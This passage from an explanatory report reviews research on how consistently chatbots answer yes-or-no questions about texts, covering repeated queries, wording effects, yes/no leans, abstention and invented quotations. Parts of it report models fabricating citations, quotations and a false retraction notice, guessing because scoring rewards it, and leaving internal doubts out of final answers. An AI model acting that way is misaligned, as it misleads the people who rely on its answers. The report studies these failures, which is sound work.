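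Larger models are not necessarily more consistent. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) tested models on financial tasks. At temperature zero, two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters gave the same output every time, while GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion, had a consistency of only 12.5%. These results come from 16 runs per condition, and the tasks included writing database queries and answering from retrieved documents, where the output can vary in more ways than a single-letter answer can. GPT-OSS-120B is also a reasoning model, which may affect its consistency more than its size does.

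A newer model isn't always more consistent either. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to mark 11 patterns of distorted thinking as present or absent in texts, with five runs each. Agreement between runs was moderate to substantial, and higher for GPT-4, the older model.

Models change their answers far more often on hard questions. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme built 500 legal questions from US appeals court decisions in which the judges had split two to one. Each question summarised the facts and the best arguments for both sides in about 665 words, with the names changed, and the model had to choose which party should win. The researchers put each question to three models, 20 times per model, at temperature zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed its answer at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. OpenAI's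 reasoning model o1, whose temperature is fixed at 1, did so on 14 of the 50 questions they tried with it.

These rates are high partly because a question counted as unstable if even one of its 20 answers differed. For GPT-4o and Gemini, many of the unstable questions had only one or two answers that differed from the rest. The prompt also told the models to think step by step, which produced long responses in which small differences could grow. But the questions were also close calls. A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in either. The answers differed only in the weight given to each argument.

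Claude's steadier answers were no more accurate than GPT-4o's. Claude agreed with the court 52.9% of the time and GPT-4o 53.9%, both barely better than a coin toss. All of these models date from 2024, so the rates don't show how a chatbot from late 2026 would do, though close cases will always be the most likely to get different answers when the question is repeated.

Yagubyan's results show how a few close questions can dominate an average. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini compared two good answers to each of 29 questions and chose the better one, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of the choices differed from the model's majority choice for that question. The rate was at most 4% for GPT-4o mini and 6% for GPT-4.1 mini on half of the questions, but over 20% on eight of the 29. Not all of this variation was chance, because Yagubyan randomly varied which answer came first, and GPT-4o mini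 tended to prefer the first one. The repeated queries were therefore not strictly identical.

Newer models still vary when a task has many steps. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), AI agents analysed simulated financial data and reached a yes-or-no conclusion about whether returns were predictable. Two runs on the same data disagreed 12% of the time for Anthropic's Opus, 15% for OpenAI's Sol and 20% for its Terra. An agent that chooses its own analysis can diverge in many more ways than a chatbot reading one abstract, so GPT-5.4's 8.3% in the screening test is the better guide for questions about texts. That figure comes from a single pair of runs, however.

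### The 719 hypotheses

Washington State University said in a press release that ChatGPT had earned a low D for judging scientific claims. The study behind the release, *Unstable Intelligence* (Cicek, Ulu and colleagues, 2025), used 719 hypotheses from 127 open-access articles in nine marketing and management journals. The researchers asked ChatGPT whether each hypothesis was true or false, repeating the same prompt ten times for each. They tested GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and GPT-5 mini in mid-2025, and marked an answer as right if it matched the article's finding.

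According to the paper, ChatGPT received only the hypothesis and none of the article's text, so it had to predict the result or recall it from training. The study therefore doesn't test how well a chatbot reads.

| | GPT-3.5, 2024 | GPT-5 mini, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 76.5% | 80% |
| Right in all ten runs | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Wrong in all ten runs | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Some right, some wrong | 19.8% | 13.2% |
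| Accuracy on unsupported hypotheses | 13.6% | 16.4% |

GPT-5 mini's flip rate was 13.2% in 2025. Cicek and colleagues call the consistency poor and emphasise that over a quarter of the hypotheses got at least one wrong answer. But about half of those hypotheses got ten wrong answers out of ten, which is inaccurate but consistent. On the hypotheses where GPT-5 mini changed its answer, it was right about 54% of the time. Cicek said in Washington State University's *AI gets a D* that several hypotheses got five "true" answers and five "false" ones.

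The press release also says that ChatGPT was only about 60% better than chance. This comes from the kappa formula with chance agreement set at 50%:

(0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

(The release gives the same figure for both years, but the 2024 accuracy of 76.5% would make it 53%.) Chance agreement would be 50% if half of the hypotheses were supported, or if the comparison were with a coin. The paper does not report how many were supported, but its other figures show that it was far more than half. Let b be the share of supported hypotheses and s the accuracy on them. Then in 2025

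0.80 = s × b + 0.164 × (1 − b)

Since s cannot exceed 1, b must be at least 76%, so a program that always answered "true" would have been right at least 76% of the time. GPT-5 mini beat that program by at most four percentage points, and did worse than it if more than 80% of the hypotheses were supported. GPT-3.5, tested on the same hypotheses, could have beaten the program by only about half a point. Adjusting kappa for how often the answer was actually "true" brings the 2025 figure to no more than about 0.23, so the "60%" makes ChatGPT look much better at this task than it was.

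Cicek and colleagues infer from the 16.4% that ChatGPT has a strong tendency to confirm whatever it is told. That may be true, but ChatGPT could also be making a reasonable guess. Researchers mostly propose plausible hypotheses, and journals mostly publish supported ones, so a model that doesn't know the result will be right more often if it guesses "true". The test cannot distinguish such guessing from a habit of agreeing. Some unsupported hypotheses may also be true, since a study can fail to detect a real effect, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not verify this.

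The same uncertainty affects Cicek and colleagues' finding about types of hypothesis. ChatGPT averaged 9.3 right answers out of ten on mediation hypotheses, which say that one thing affects another by way of a third. It averaged 7.4 on moderation hypotheses, which say that the strength of an effect depends on something else. They attribute the gap to a weakness in conditional reasoning. But if the articles supported a larger share of their mediation hypotheses than of their moderation hypotheses, a model that nearly always answered "true" would show the same gap even if it reasoned equally well about both.

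HealthDay's *AI gets a D when judging scientific medical claims* (2026) presented the study as a test of medical claims, though the hypotheses came from marketing and management research. The study is still a useful warning about questions like Mason City's. A chatbot given only the title of a frequently challenged book may also base its answer on what such books usually contain, and it may give the same answer every time.

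### What asking again can repair

An office can ask the same question several times and take the majority answer. If the chatbot is right about a text with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, a majority of five is right with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The three terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five right answers.

| Right on one run | Right by majority of 5 | Right by majority of 11 |
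|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 94% | 99% |
| 60% | 68% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 16% | 8% |

Taking a majority vote over repeated answers makes the model's more frequent answer even more likely to be the final one. This greatly improves accuracy on a text that the model gets right 80% of the time, but reduces it on one that the model gets right 30% of the time.

The percentages in the first column apply to a single text, but people often mistake them for a chatbot's overall accuracy. Two hypothetical chatbots could each be right 80% of the time across 1,000 texts. The first has an 80% chance of being right each time it is asked about a text, so asking five times and taking the majority answer raises its accuracy to 94%. The second is always right about 800 texts and always wrong about the other 200, so its accuracy stays at 80% however many times it is asked.

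In the test by Cicek and colleagues, ChatGPT was much closer to the second chatbot. In 2025 it gave three or fewer right answers out of ten for 17.9% of the hypotheses, and a majority vote would have got all of those wrong. Voting could therefore have raised its accuracy from 80% to at most 82.1%.

Yagubyan calculated that the majority answer from 11 runs would match the majority answer from all 50 runs 95% of the time on average, and that the most variable questions would need 15 runs. Repeating a question this many times usually identifies the answer the model gives most often, but that answer may still be wrong.

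For a one-word answer, a single query at temperature zero usually gives the same answer as a majority vote over many runs. If "Yes" is more likely than "No", it will win most large votes at temperature 1 and will also be the answer at temperature zero. Consistent with this, Reiss found that answers at the two temperatures agreed with an alpha of 0.75 when he used one run of each, and 0.91 when he took the majority of ten. Temperature zero is a less dependable substitute for a vote when the model writes out its reasoning first, because choosing the most likely next word at every step can lead to a conclusion that most runs would not reach.

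An office that mainly wants to avoid missing something can flag a text if any run returns "yes", rather than taking a majority. This raises sensitivity, but each extra run adds another chance of a false positive, just as each extra chunk of a novel does.

Figalová and colleagues calculated that passing every record that either of their two GPT-5.4 runs had passed would have found 276 of the 316 eligible studies, or 87%, compared with about 83% for a single run. Reviewers would have had to read 548 full texts instead of about 500. That extra reading is reasonable for a review in which missing studies would be a serious problem.

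The gain was small because the two runs mostly missed the same studies. Each run missed about 17% of the eligible studies, and 40 were missed by both. If the runs had been independent and every eligible study equally likely to be missed, both would have missed only about nine. Comparing the runs would have pointed a human reader to the 29 eligible studies on which they disagreed, but nothing in the answers would have flagged the 40 that both missed.

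## Does the wording of the question change the answer?

Two people who want to know the same thing about a book rarely type the same question. One may ask whether it contains a sex act, and another whether there is a sex act in it. Those questions mean the same thing, so if a chatbot says "yes" to one and "no" to the other, one of the answers is wrong. But whether the book explicitly describes a sex act and whether it relates at all to sex are different questions, so a chatbot can answer them differently and be right each time.

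A novel whose only love scene ends at the bedroom door relates to sex but doesn't explicitly describe a sex act. Whether it contains one depends on whether an implied act counts. The words "at all" in the NEH prompt and the reporters' use of "explicit" in the Mason City case similarly changed what counted as a yes.

Some combinations of answers are wrong for any book. A book that explicitly describes a sex act also contains a sex act, and a book that contains a sex act relates to sex. If a chatbot says "yes" when asked whether a book explicitly describes a sex act but "no" when asked whether it relates to sex, at least one answer is wrong, and an office can notice this without checking the book.

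It can be hard to tell whether a rewording has kept the meaning. For *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Claude 3 Opus wrote four new versions of each prompt, and three people rated whether each pair of versions set the same task. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) shows why such a check is useful. For that paper, GPT-5.4 wrote three new versions of a prompt for labelling work tasks as exposed to automation or not. On 1,000 tasks, the new prompts gave the same label as the original 88.7%, 87.0% and 84.3% of the time. On a finer scale of exposure, the new prompts agreed more with each other than with the original. Each came within one step of the original for 96% to 98% of tasks, while all three came within one step of each other for 99.8%. GPT-5.4 may have shifted the criterion slightly in the same direction each time, in which case some of the disagreement with the original isn't error.

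Some of the change in answers after rewording may be ordinary variation between identical queries. *JudgeSense* (2026) separates the two effects by measuring how often a model gives the same answer when the prompt is reworded and when it is repeated unchanged. Across 25 models that judged texts on four tasks, answers matched less often after rewording than after repetition in almost every case.

### Nine ways to ask about an insurance claim

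Steve's car insurance covers accessories "while in or on the car", and an accident damages his GPS device. Is the damage covered? Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, put 138 scenarios like this one to 15 language models, because some judges and scholars had suggested asking chatbots what ordinary people understand by a word in a legal text. Each model received every scenario with nine versions of the question. The researchers defined a model's majority judgment as the answer it gave most often for a scenario, "covered" or "not covered". The table, calculated from the researchers' counts, shows how often each version produced the opposite answer.

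| Version of the question | Against the model's own majority |
|---|---|
| Is John covered, yes or no? | 9% |
| Is John covered, no or yes? | 13% |
| Is John not covered? | 24% |
| Do you agree that John is covered? | 24% |
| Options: A. not covered, B. covered | 24% |
| Options: A. covered, B. not covered | 39% |
| Do you disagree that John is not covered? | 44% |
| Do you agree that John is not covered? | 50% |
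| Do you disagree that John is covered? | 61% |

Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario produced the same judgment in all nine versions of the question. This is a very strict test, and many of the models were small. GPT-4, the strongest, gave the same judgment in all nine versions on only five of the 138 scenarios, but in at least seven versions on 125. Much of the inconsistency comes from negatives that few offices would put in a prompt, such as "Do you disagree that John is not covered?", which would confuse many people. Yet even with the four worst versions removed, the models gave the same judgment in all five remaining versions only 33% of the time.

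The plain version produced the most consistent answers and, for GPT-4, the closest to human judgment. About 30 people judged each scenario. With a cutoff chosen to fit their answers, GPT-4's probabilities on the plain version predicted the human majority 83% of the time, while always answering "covered" would have been right 61% of the time. This supports asking in the affirmative and avoiding "agree" and "disagree", although all of these models are now old.

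Rewording can also change the answers by disrupting the format of the reply. In *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024) ran GPT-3.5 on 12 labelling tasks with up to 500 texts each, comparing 30 repetitions of one prompt with sets of ten machine-written paraphrases. Most tasks were stable under repetition, but on several, even mild paraphrases lowered agreement below the usual threshold of 0.8 on Krippendorff's alpha. One of these tasks was sorting survey answers by the issue that voters considered most important, and agreement rose sharply when the researchers removed replies that weren't in the requested format. The same filter barely helped when GPT-3.5 had to guess a person's vote from a profile without political details, so the instability there came from the task itself.

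### Measuring a lean towards yes or no

A model that favours one answer regardless of the text will contradict itself when the question is reversed. Suppose a researcher asks "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" about the same set of clauses. A consistent model says "yes" to exactly one of the two for each clause. If a is the share of "yes" answers to the first question and d the share to the second, then

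lean = a + d − 1

A consistent model scores 0, one that always says "yes" scores 1, and one that always says "no" scores −1. The method saves the work of producing reference answers, but the score doesn't show whether a model prefers a word or has difficulty with "disagree".

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, used such reversals to look for the human tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. He gave five models questions about legal texts, 3,394 of them in English. He first offered two options, such as "valid" or "void", then turned the first option into a yes-or-no question. GPT-4o chose the first option 2,129 times but said "yes" only 1,249 times. Braun concluded that the models tend to answer "no" in English, whether "no" means agreement or disagreement.

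His own counts for the reversed questions don't support this conclusion.

| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree …?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree …?" | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1% | 59.0% | +0.26 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 41.7% | 78.4% | +0.20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.3% | 52.7% | +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.0% | 92.1% | +0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 41.8% | 56.5% | −0.02 |

By this measure, four models leaned towards "yes" and GPT-4o hardly leaned at all. This differs from Braun's result because Braun compared the number of "no" answers to the "disagree" question with the number of times the model had chosen the second option. Answering "no" to that question means not disagreeing that the clause is valid, which corresponds to the first option. GPT-4o's answers did fall from 2,129 to 1,249, but a preference for the first option would explain the drop equally well, because the option that became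 "yes" had always come first in the original question. The lean also varies with language, and Mistral's was −0.15 in German.

Earlier work mostly reported a lean towards "yes". Barrie and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Dentella, Günther and Leivada whose title reports "a yes-response bias" in three language models. In *Language in Vivo vs. in Silico* (2024), Bard and ChatGPT-3.5 were right more often about grammatical sentences than ungrammatical ones. This could reflect a lean towards answering "yes, this is grammatical" or a failure to notice mistakes.

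Newer models also lean toward "yes" or "no", and the direction varies by model. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* tested ten recent models on moral dilemmas, asking each model both whether it approved of a course of action and whether it opposed it. With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a lean of −0.91, meaning it said "yes" less than 5% of the time across the two forms of the question. About three-quarters of this lean was a preference for the word "no", and the rest came from the order of the options in the prompt.

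GPT-5.6 Luna, also with reasoning off, had a lean of only −0.08 and would have passed a reversal test. But when the options were labelled A and B, it strongly favoured whichever one meant "yes" (+0.42 on the same scale). A reversal test with "yes" and "no" can therefore miss a lean that appears with other labels.

These leans may be larger than those on questions about texts, because moral dilemmas are often close calls. The paper models the chance that a model endorses a course of action as

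p = σ((θ ± m) / s)

Here θ is how strongly the model favours the course, m is the size of the lean and s is how gradually the model's answers change. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The sign is plus when the lean helps the course and minus when the lean works against it. Suppose m is 0.3 and s is 0.1. If θ is only 0.1, the model endorses the course 98% of the time with one wording and 12% with the other. If θ is 0.8, it endorses the course over 99% of the time with both. A lean will likewise do the most harm when a text is borderline.

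Which answer a model favors depends partly on its training. On the plain insurance question, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B answered "covered" for 80 of the 138 scenarios, while the version trained to follow instructions answered "not covered" for all of them. The task also matters. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tests whether models flag content correctly. In one set, Qwen2.5 7B wrongly flagged 21% of the acceptable items and missed none of the items it should have flagged, but in another set it missed 47% of them.

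Even the letters used for the options can change a model's answers. The models in that test replied with one letter for "flag" and another for "do not flag". Swapping the letters cut the share of acceptable items that Gemma 2 9B wrongly flagged from 26% to 4%, but raised the share of bad items it missed from 6% to 46%. These are small models, but the result is a good reason to try both letter assignments before trusting an error rate.

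### Defining the terms

The answer to "Is this a protest?" can depend on how "protest" is defined. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) compares the rulebooks of four projects that label or count protests and finds that they define the word differently. A prompt that uses the word without defining it leaves the model to choose a definition, as the NEH prompt did with "DEI". Courts have the same difficulty deciding whether a rule that bans vehicles from a park covers an ambulance. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that asking a model for the ordinary meaning of a word assumes that there is one correct answer.

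A fuller prompt specifies what counts. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) contrasts "Is the following (Turkish) post offensive?", which doesn't define "offensive", with a prompt about whether a post by an American partisan shows solidarity with their own party. The second prompt counts posts directed at political allies and excludes those directed at opponents or at people outside politics.

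Defining the types of error in the question can make a model much better at finding them. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), researchers planted errors in written chains of reasoning and had a model look for them. One prompt asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. Another defined omissions, contradictions and hallucinations (made-up content) and asked which of these, if any, was present. With the second prompt, the model detected 48 percentage points more of the omissions, with no increase in false positives. Part of the gain probably came from changing what counted as an error, since a missing step is not obviously a "factual or logical error". The change is still useful to someone who wants to find omissions.

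A third prompt, aimed at omissions, raised the share of omissions found by another 11 percentage points, but it also raised the false positive rate from 20% to 50%. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 texts, 100 of them with an omission, it would find 11 more omissions and wrongly flag 270 more texts. The prompt was also worse at finding contradictions and hallucinations.

The benefit is less certain for other tasks. Halterman and Keith found that a detailed codebook made labels more accurate, but Huotala and colleagues gained little by refining their screening criteria. A model may also rely on what it has learned about a word and ignore the definition in the prompt. An ordinary accuracy score won't reveal this when the definition and the usual meaning lead to the same answers. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) therefore reassigns the definitions, so that a model's answers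 show whether it is following them or the label names. An office could run a similar test on a few texts. If its prompt defines "sex act" to include kissing, the answer for a novel with nothing beyond a kiss should change to "yes".

Much of the more detailed advice on prompts is based on custom. *Introducing HALC* (2025) recommends reusing the definitions, instructions, examples and answer codes from the manual that human readers use, but acknowledges that it is still unclear how far to adapt them. No style of wording reliably helps, either. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* examined six features of wording, including whether the prompt gives the model a role to play, and none consistently increased agreement between models.

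### The form of the reply

An office that wants to avoid forced guesses can add a "cannot tell" option. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) tested this by adding "Unknown" to questions that models had already answered without it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had correctly answered 78.4% of a set of logic problems called FLD, but it chose "Unknown" for 42.4% of them when it had the option. Since it had got only 21.6% wrong before, at least about half of the "Unknown" replies must have replaced correct answers, assuming its answers would otherwise have stayed the same. Using a synonym or even a random word instead of "Unknown" had a similar effect.

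The same model used the option too little in other tests. On LogiQA, another set of reasoning questions, it had been wrong 26.6% of the time but chose "Unknown" for only 3.6% of questions. It hardly ever chose it on three sets of science, medical and general knowledge questions. So the option is no substitute for measuring errors, and a "cannot tell" is weak evidence that the text lacks the answer. The option still has a use that these tests don't measure. It would have let the VA's tool report that a document gave no information about patient care. An office should test the option on texts known to lack the relevant facts as well as on complete ones.

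Limiting the reply to one word has shown a modest benefit. In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (2023), models answered each question about a short text three times, and their answers were more stable when they had to use one word. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) kept the one-word instruction because it had helped the models in that earlier test. It also scored "unclear" and "maybe" as wrong, which would be unfair if the text were unclear. The 2023 test used older models such as Bard and Falcon. The limit probably matters less for current reasoning models, which generate hidden text before giving a one-word reply.

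People often advise making a model reason before it gives its verdict, but the evidence on yes-or-no questions is mixed. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Claude Opus 5 showed several kinds of bias with reasoning off and only small ones at its maximum reasoning setting, but GPT-5.6 Luna favoured the affirmative verdict at every level of reasoning. The experiment varied how much the models reasoned, not whether a visible explanation came before or after the answer. The advice about order is still based mostly on custom.

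Another option is to let the chatbot answer in its own words and have a second model record the decision. The same experiment tested this on its dilemmas, and two different recording models agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both had scored. The decisions also matched the chatbots' numerical ratings of the same dilemmas fairly well, with a typical correlation of 0.87. This method makes the answer depend less on a chatbot's preference for "yes" or "no", but it takes two queries per text, and the decision may still be wrong.

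### Choosing the wording that gives the wanted answer

If equivalent questions get different answers, someone who wants a particular answer can keep rewording the question until the chatbot gives it. Purushothama and colleagues call this "prompt shopping" and warn that parties to a lawsuit could do it. Researchers can also do it, sometimes unintentionally.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of model and prompt affects research findings. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from social science with 18 models and five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran each test once with human labels and once with the labels from each combination of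 model and prompt.

GPT-4o, the best model, led to a wrong conclusion 31% of the time. That figure is the average of two error rates. When the human labels showed no significant difference, GPT-4o's labels showed a significant difference in 26% of cases. When the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels failed to show it in 32% of cases and reversed its direction in another 4%. Labels assigned at random led to a wrong conclusion 53% of the time. The human labels are a sample, so some borderline conclusions could have been different with another sample.

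A researcher who could choose any of the combinations could find a false difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed, and could reverse 68.3% of the real differences. The abstract attributes this to "just a handful of prompt paraphrases", but the researcher would also be choosing among 18 models, some of them very weak. With only the seven best models, the researcher could find a false difference for 69.7% of hypotheses. That is still far too many, though the researcher would be choosing among at least 35 combinations. The figures don't show how much wording alone contributes.

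Baumann and colleagues also report that the type and detail of the prompt accounted for less than 1% of the variation in wrong conclusions that they could explain. Wording may still matter, because their analysis explained only 15% of the total variation and recorded only whether a prompt included examples and how detailed it was. It also held the accuracy of the labels constant, which removes the main way a better prompt would help.

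They recommend that researchers register their models and prompts in advance and report every combination they try. An office can do much the same by fixing its question before it sees any answers. It can also run several paraphrases of the question on part of the data and compare the results, as *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) suggests. Barrie and colleagues found that testing 2% of their data was enough to show the main patterns for most datasets, at a total cost of about three dollars. This test will show which texts get different answers when the wording changes, but, like repeating a query, it won't show which answer is right.

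## Where do made-up answers and made-up reasons come from?

A chatbot asked whether a little-known novel contains a sex act might reply, "Yes. Anna and the priest spend the night together in chapter 12." If the prompt gave only the novel's title, the "yes" may be a guess. Even if the prompt included the whole novel, chapter 12 may have no such scene. And if the scene is there, it may not have influenced the "yes". People call all three problems hallucinations, but they have different causes, and a check that catches one can miss another.

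### Answering about a text the model doesn't have

A closed-book answer depends on what the training data contained about the book, which can be a lot for a famous novel. In 2023, the Library Innovation Lab at Harvard Law School chose Toni Morrison's *The Bluest Eye* for a test. The web has so much about the novel, including disputes over its place in schools, that even small models had probably picked some of it up. But reviews and complaints aren't a fair sample of a book. Complaints concentrate on the scenes that upset someone, and a plot summary may leave those scenes out.

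The training data may contain only one review of an obscure novel. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, mostly OpenAI researchers, explain why models get such rare facts wrong. Unlike spelling, a person's birthday can't be learned from patterns. They show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model fresh from its initial training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The contents of an obscure novel are a little easier to guess because the genre gives a clue, but a model can't tell from the title alone whether a particular scene exists.

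The same researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. A guess at a yes-or-no question is much harder to spot, because it will often be right and can easily be the same every time.

Retracted research is a useful test of closed-book answers because the right answer is on record. In *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and Katsirea (2025) had GPT-4o mini rate the quality of 217 widely discussed studies, 30 times each. All the studies had been retracted or had raised other serious concerns, but none of the 6,510 reports mentioned this. Thelwall said in Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* that ChatGPT also "reported some retracted facts as true".

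That test included no question about retraction, so the model might have had the information and left it out. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 of these articles and asked whether each had been retracted, yes or no. All had been retracted well before the models' training data ended. GPT-OSS-120B answered "yes" for 18%, Gemma 3 27B for 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B for 12%. The models wrongly answered "yes" in only 28 of nearly 49,000 answers about articles that no journal had retracted, a specificity above 99.9%. But because they missed most of the retracted articles, a "no" gave almost no reassurance about a suspect article.

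When the models said "no", they often explained that the title and abstract gave no sign of a retraction. That was true but irrelevant, since authors write an abstract before a journal retracts the article. The models had answered a question about the supplied text when the user had asked about something outside it. A web search would settle most of these cases, but these models couldn't search.

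### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues blame much of the guessing on how developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, and answering "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing is always at least as good. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests will tend to produce models that guess.

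The incentive to guess is especially strong for yes-or-no questions. On average, a blind guess at a birthday scores about 1/365 of a point, while a coin toss between yes and no scores half a point.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right about a novel. With ordinary scoring it should answer, because it will earn 0.6 points on average. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3), and answering earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. The model does better to say "I don't know".

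The argument proves that guessing raises scores on these tests, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing in real use the tests cause. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to a second incentive. Developers also train models on human ratings, and people often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one. If that incentive matters as much, changing how the tests are scored won't be enough. A penalty for wrong answers also helps only if the model can estimate its own chance of being right, and the confidence stated by the models Godhwani and Benrimoh tested was sometimes badly wrong. Kalai and colleagues concede that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" ignores how serious a mistake is.

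Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, provide some evidence that scoring matters. They followed Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The model generally became better at declining unanswerable questions as it trained first on example answers and then on preference data, which mark one response as better than another. It became worse in the final stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct. That fits the scoring argument but leaves open how much human ratings matter. An important exception to the early improvement was questions about a situation with key details missing, which is the kind an office asks when its document is incomplete. On these questions, the model's ability to decline fell sharply in the first stage.

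### Whether models can decline

*AbstentionBench* contains more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog and states the dose per kilogram, but not the dog's weight. The researchers made others by deleting the facts from mathematics problems and leaving only the final question. They tested 20 models, including GPT-4o and o1, and measured how often each one declined, hedged or pointed out what was missing.

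The results ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions that nobody can answer to almost zero on a set of medical questions. Larger versions of Llama did no better than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in reasoning declined 24% less often on average than the models they were built from, and they often made up the missing facts. Their reasoning sometimes included doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have internal signs that a problem can't be solved, but their answers don't indicate this.

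One easy remedy is to tell the model when it shouldn't answer. When Kirichenko and colleagues added general instructions describing such situations, models declined more often, with little increase in unnecessary refusals. An office could add similar instructions, and could include a few invented titles in its list of books to check whether the chatbot responds that it doesn't recognise them.

Models can make up answers even when the prompt lets them say they are unsure. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) tested models' recall of European and Saudi data protection law, and every prompt allowed the model to reply that there was no such article or that it was unsure. GPT-OSS-120B still fabricated 24% of its 153 answers, for example by citing the wrong article or one that doesn't exist, and got 60% right. GPT-OSS-120B dates from 2025 and the models in *AbstentionBench* are no newer,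 so the flagship models of late 2026 may do better.

### Invented quotations

An office can ask the chatbot to support each "yes" with a quotation. If the model doesn't have the text, it may invent the quotation too. Thelwall asked the models to copy out the retraction notice "if relevant", but didn't supply one. For a mathematics article that no journal had retracted, one model wrote a complete notice in which only the article's title was real. It named the wrong journal, accused the article's authors of plagiarism and listed three papers they had supposedly copied.

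Newer models still make up references. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the share of responses with a fabricated reference ranged from 10.2% to 98.4% across models. For the five models released in 2026, the share was 35.3%.

Chatbots can make up quotations even when the user supplies a text to copy from. In September 2024, for *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*, Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (2025) gave Microsoft's Copilot five published sets of interviews and documents and asked for the main themes, with quotations. They searched the data for every quotation and found that, by their averages, 33 of the 58 were fabricated and three were altered. The rate varied greatly between datasets. Copilot also took most of its material from the first two or three pages, though some datasets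 ran to more than 150, so much of the text may never have reached the model.

The researchers who had originally published the data didn't score perfectly either. On average, 15% of the quotations in their papers also counted as fabricated. Some of these may be genuine, because one team had released only 15 of its 54 interviews, and a quotation from any of the others would have been impossible to find. (In November 2025, Jowsey and colleagues replaced an incorrect supplementary list of the quotations and a chart of their accuracy.)

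Other tests had better results. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025) describes a more structured analysis of material that Copilot had also handled. The author checked 21 of the 273 quotations from this analysis and found every one word for word in the data. That is encouraging, but a sample of 21 could easily contain no invented quotations even if 10% of the full set were invented. In *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025), GPT-4o worked from interview transcripts, and 27% of the excerpts from one version of the system were summaries, not the speaker's words. Such summaries may be accurate, but readers will take them for what the person said.

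The best recent evidence comes from *Verifiable by Construction*, in which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models sections of medical guidelines and 222 questions, and told the models to follow every claim with an exact quotation. Software checked whether each quotation appeared in the cited section, ignoring small formatting differences. Another model then judged whether the quotations supported every part of the claim. Its verdicts agreed well with those of two of the researchers on 70 cases (kappa above 0.8 with each).

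| Model | Quotations found in the cited section | Claims fully supported by their quotations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.0% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 66.2% | 36.2% |

The last column covers only claims that had at least one genuine quotation. Strong models given the text now rarely misquote it, but some small ones still often do. Even an accurate quotation may not fully support the claim. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should start low-dose aspirin at 12 weeks of pregnancy, but the passage it quoted recommended the aspirin without mentioning when to start.

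Most of these gaps came from quoting too little, not from making things up. When Zhang and colleagues had a model search the same guideline sections for the missing support, the share of all of Claude Opus 5's claims that had full support rose from 37% to 85%. Most models also did better when told that their quotations must support every point, though a gap remained.

### What a quotation can prove

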